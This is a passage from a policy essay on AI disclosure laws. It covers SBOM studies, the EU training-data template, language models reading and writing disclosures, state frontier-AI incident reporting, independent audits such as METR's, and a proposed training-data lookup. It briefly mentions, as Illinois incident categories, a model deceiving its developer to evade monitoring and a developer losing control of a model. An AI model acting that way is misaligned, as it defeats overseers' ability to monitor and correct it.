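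The closest rule in force is probably the Consumer Duty, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in July 2023. Financial firms must communicate in a way that retail customers are likely to understand, test their communications where appropriate, and monitor the results. But the Duty sets no pass mark, firms do the testing themselves, and customers cannot sue over a breach. Its effect is also hard to measure because it took effect for nearly all retail financial firms at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group.

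Testing every firm's customers would be expensive. A firm could coach customers on the test questions, or raise its score by turning away people who struggle with them.

One cheap test of the form itself could give AI documents much of the benefit. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the EU's AI Office test each field of its training-data template on the people meant to use it, for instance in a workshop. Thirty photographers could each get a completed summary and try to find out whether it covers their websites. If most failed, the office could change the template, which would improve every developer's next summary.

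### Component lists for machines

Shorter text doesn't help a reader who needs every detail, so some duties instead require a format that programs can read. Software companies have tried this on a large scale with the software bill of materials (SBOM), a structured inventory of a program's components. In December 2021, researchers announced a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, and companies had to work out which of their programs contained it. Companies with good inventories could search them to find out.

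A US executive order in May 2021 brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing. The NTIA, a federal agency, then listed seven minimum elements: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its relationship to other components, who compiled the SBOM, and when. Most SBOMs use one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. In a Linux Foundation survey of 341 organisations, 90% were using SBOMs or planning to.

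In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) had GitHub generate inventories for 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages. None met the NTIA's minimum, because all lacked the supplier's name. Yet in nearly every language, the researchers could match these inventories to more known security flaws than they could inventories from other tools. A security team needs the component's name and exact version far more than the supplier's name. The inventories therefore informed their readers despite failing the standard, which is the reverse of nominal compliance.

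*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three other tools and found that none filled in the supplier field either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has drafted a new list of minimum elements that would make the field harder to fill, because it would have to name the software's producer rather than its distributor.

Disagreement about what a program contains matters more than missing names. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 real projects and collected 55,444 inventories. On average, the tools agreed on only 7.84% to 12.77% of the packages, depending on the programming language. They got the licence right less than 20% of the time, so an attribution notice compiled from these inventories would contain many mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools. The problems remained,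 and the new versions often disagreed with the old ones. One cause is that the standards leave the scope of the list unclear, so two tools can both follow a standard and still count different things.

Few public projects seem to publish inventories. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Wild SBOMs*, searched more than 94 million repositories and found about 78,000 unique inventory files. Companies may give inventories to customers privately, so the total number is probably higher.

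These studies suggest that a standard format for AI disclosures would do little good unless the rule also defines exactly what to count. The EU's training-data template has this problem with crawled websites, because a developer that took its pages from Common Crawl does not have to list any domains.

### One place to look

The AI Act also lets developers publish their summaries wherever they like. The website *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* notes that no single registry exists and tries to fill the gap with its own dataset. The dataset covers only Google, Meta and Microsoft so far, but it already makes comparison easier than working through the separate documents. For example, the summaries for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark report the largest size range for text, while those for Microsoft's Phi-4 models report the middle one.

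Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to host all the summaries on one portal, with an online form that guides developers through each field. They also suggest that developers keep old versions available and say explicitly when a field does not apply, because a blank could mean either "no" or an oversight. They want each summary to state whether it covers a new or modified model, and to link to the base model's summary. That would settle cases like GPT-5.6 Sol, where outsiders could not tell whether a summary was missing or unnecessary.

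Shen and colleagues also recommend a common format and a single website. The DSA database shows the limits of such a system, since it made platforms' records easy to find and compare but accepted "VIDE" as a statement of facts.

### Language models as readers

Programs can now read ordinary prose, so some disclosures may not need a special format. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six older programs built to analyse privacy policies. They used the policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu, totalling 52,601 words. The models got a single instruction and no special training.

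One task was to find contradictory statements. The older program, PolicyLint, flagged five contradictions, all in the policy of the clothing retailer Shein, and the researchers judged all five to be false alarms. The language models found substantially more real contradictions, and they matched or beat the older programs on nearly every other task.

On a separate set of policies that experts had labelled, the models had to identify the companies that collect data and those that receive it. Of the recipients they identified, 91.4% matched the experts' labels, but they found only 70.8% of the recipients the experts had labelled. Aryal and colleagues note that human annotators agree with each other at similar rates. Still, if an app shares location data with ten companies, a list with this error rate would include about seven. Because the models miss recipients more often than they add false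 ones, a user can trust an answer that an app shares their location more than an answer that it doesn't.

The test covered only ten policies, and both models are now out of date, so newer ones may do better. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The pipeline in *AI Transparency Atlas* scored the documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3.

*Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025) goes further with PoliAnalyzer, which uses a language model to turn a privacy policy into formal rules and then checks them against one user's preferences. P3P aimed at the same result but failed partly because websites could send browsers nonsense codes. PoliAnalyzer uses the policy's text, which a company has more reason to get right because regulators can punish false promises. It can also check every site users visit, even when they have no question in mind.

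But no reader can extract what a document leaves out. A language model that reads "we may share information with partners" can report only that. If companies expect programs to read their disclosures, they may also start writing to satisfy those programs, as websites did with P3P.

### Language models as writers

The same technology makes compliance documents easy to produce. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested a system that writes model cards from the files in a model's repository. For 48 models on Hugging Face, over half of the cards were fully correct, and most errors in the rest were minor. A second tool rearranged existing cards into a standard template with little loss of text. Rearranging cards this way seems harmless and would make them easier to compare.

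Making documents easier to write causes problems when the law rewards documents more than the work behind them. In Takáts's model of bank reporting, with the invented figures used earlier, monitoring a transaction costs $50 and filing a report costs $100. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would save money by reporting every transaction and monitoring none, whatever the fine for omissions. AI rules could create a similar incentive, because testing a model for bias may take days, while a chatbot can write a paragraph about bias in seconds.

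Johnston alleges that this has already happened. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic had an AI write the statement it published under California's AB 2013. Johnston cites the formatting, the word "DRAFT" in the PDF's title, and the AI detector Pangram, which classified the text as entirely AI-generated. Pangram claims to misjudge one human text in 10,000, and Johnston concludes that the chance of AI authorship is about 99.99%. The error rate alone doesn't support that figure, because the chance also depends on how common AI-written statements are, and a detector may do worse on formulaic legal prose. The evidence makes AI authorship plausible but does not prove it.

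Johnston's complaints about the statement's content don't depend on who wrote it. The law calls for the number of data points in the datasets, and the statement gives "billions of tokens", although Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. For the period of collection, it refers readers to each model's system card, but Johnston could not find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. It says the data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which is true of any dataset. Even so, Johnston thinks it may be the best of the companies' statements.

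His most useful observation came from an experiment in which he gave Claude the text of the law and asked for a deliberately vague statement for an imaginary AI company. The results resembled the statement Anthropic had published, and some phrases were nearly identical. A regulator could use this as an easy test of nominal compliance. If a chatbot can write much the same document from the statute alone, the document gives readers almost no information about the company.

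### Answering the reader's question

A lookup gives a reader one answer instead of a long list. Shen and colleagues propose one for people who want to know whether a model's training data includes their own work or personal details, and OLMoTrace does something similar for a developer that publishes all its data.

Search tools for closed datasets have mostly followed leaks and lawsuits. In 2023 *The Atlantic* built a search page for Books3, a collection of pirated books that several companies had used to train models. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000, before legal fees, for each of roughly 480,000 pirated works. Authors could search a list to see whether their works qualified. The list covers works the company downloaded, whether or not it trained on them. Both cases suggest a lookup is feasible for books, which have titles, authors and ISBNs.

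Web pages are harder to match. Shen and colleagues explain that the reliability of a match depends on how long and distinctive the text is. A search can miss paraphrases, and it can also produce false matches, because a model can produce a passage word for word without having trained on it. An author who finds her sentence in an answer can't be sure it came from her page. Shen and colleagues therefore want research on definitions of "included in the training data" that still work when the text changes slightly, perhaps by giving a probability instead of a yes or no.

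The main objection to a lookup is that it can leak the dataset. A competitor could enter ten million web addresses and keep the ones that return "yes". A lookup by personal name would also let anyone check what a company holds about somebody else.

### Reporting only serious incidents

California, New York and Illinois limit the number of reports by setting a high threshold. Their laws cover developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office.

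| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First public summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The reports are short. In California, whose reporting rules Counsel Stack reproduces, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists nearly identical requirements.

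Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines four kinds of critical incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
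- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A small office can read every report if only a few arrive each year. That matters in New York, where the new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general has since set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

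The threshold may be too high. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not count as the first kind of incident. An earlier version of New York's law, described by the National Law Review, also covered theft of the weights, unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of a developer's controls. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises. A state could learn a lot from these near misses. American pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

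The public will see very little of the reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. With so few companies covered, an office that received a single report might struggle to describe it without identifying the company. An empty summary could mean either that nothing went wrong or that a company decided its incident did not qualify. States may not see each other's reports either, so *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

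### Outside checks

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor's fee but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that the documents stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

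These auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could get a clean report. The state receives a redacted version of the report, so the auditor may know more than the regulator. The expertise is also scarce, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the field had about a year and a half to build it.

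Anthropic has given outside evaluators access to the company without a law requiring it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. METR instead examines the evidence and publishes its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

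METR's first results under this arrangement show how much the public still has to take on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot decide between them.

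OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already answered no in September, when Anthropic first committed to the idea. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

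The point about authority is the strongest, and a law like Illinois's partly addresses it, since a developer can change auditors but cannot cancel a compulsory audit. But METR seems to have seen more than the Illinois law would guarantee, so the voluntary arrangement may produce better evidence while it lasts.

Employees who know that a published statement is false are another check. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to employees who use it. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

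### Rules instead of disclosures

Sometimes a disclosure duty is a weak substitute for a rule about conduct. The FDA followed its trans fat label with such a rule. In 2015 the agency decided that manufacturers could no longer treat partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as safe, and it gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using the oils. Shoppers then no longer had to read the label or add up servings to avoid them.

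Rules also have side effects. From April 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority banned fixed fees for British overdrafts and required banks to charge a simple annual interest rate. Many banks then set a rate of about 40%, which raised costs for some customers whose arranged overdrafts had been cheap.

Several aims of AI disclosure seem better served by rules. For example, descriptions of training data are supposed to help protect people from biased models. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training, or introduce bias afterwards. A regulator that cares whether a recruitment model treats women fairly should test the model's decisions. A minimum pay rate would also do more for the people who label data than a published rate, because consumers cannot check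 what these workers earn, and someone who needs a chatbot for work has few alternatives. Shen and colleagues still want developers to disclose their labour practices, which would at least help journalists and regulators find out where a rule is needed.

Lawmakers often don't know enough about frontier AI to decide what to forbid. In that situation, a disclosure duty makes more sense than a ban, provided it gives someone the information needed to write the rule.

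### Rewriting a Californian duty

AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of "the sources or owners of the datasets" behind a generative AI system. It doesn't specify who should be able to do what with the summary, and it assigns no agency to check it. Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law pursue one clear aim, prescribe a common format, and name a primary enforcement agency with enough resources and proportionate penalties. It should not demand facts that nobody can verify. Applied to the owner of a website, this part of the law might read:

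> A website owner may use a single state web page to ask whether a developer trained a generative AI system on text or images from that site, including data the developer bought or copied from others. The developer must answer "yes", "no" or "not known" within one day and, if the answer is "yes", give the month of collection and the name of the crawler or archive. Each year the attorney general must test a sample of answers against the developer's records and publish the share that were wrong and the share that were "not known".

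A site's owner would ask whether a developer trained on that site, the developer would give one of three answers, and the attorney general would check that answer. The state page would send each question to every developer, so an owner with 400 articles on local history would ask once instead of writing to fifty companies.

Developers would probably object first that the answers reveal trade secrets. To stop a competitor from entering millions of addresses, the state could require owners to prove control of a site by placing a short code on it, as search engines already do. A competitor would then learn only about its own sites. Thousands of newspapers could still pool their answers and work out which of them a developer had used, and a string of "no" answers might reveal something about how it filters data. xAI's complaint that AB 2013 doesn't explain how it helps consumers would have less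 force against an answer that only the affected owner receives, but a court might still treat the developer's choice of sources as a secret. Journalists and researchers could not look up other people's sites, though the state could give them the published error rates and, perhaps, supervised access.

The computing demands would be small. A list of 50 million domain names, at 50 bytes each, takes up 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 240 gigabytes for Weinberg's credit file. Keeping track of which sites remain after each round of filtering would take more work, and a developer might have to reconstruct that record for older models. Small developers that use only a public archive could share one index of it. The state would need staff who can read a company's data records, and it has few now.

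A dishonest developer could answer "not known" to everything, which is why the rule requires the share of such answers to be published. The developer could also lie. Suppose the attorney general draws 200 sites at random from the developer's training records and enters them in the lookup. If the developer falsely denies using 2% of the sites it trained on, the test has about a 98% chance of catching at least one false answer. If it lies about only one site in a thousand, say a few newspapers that might sue, the chance drops to about 18%. The attorney general should therefore also test the sites whose owners have complained. The test still depends on the records, so the rule would need to require developers to keep them and protect employees who report that records were deleted.

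Text written by other models is harder to deal with. A developer could have a model rewrite a million web pages, train on the rewritten versions and answer "no" for every original site. The rule could count rewritten text as coming from the original site, but a developer that buys such text may not know which pages it came from and could then honestly answer "not known".
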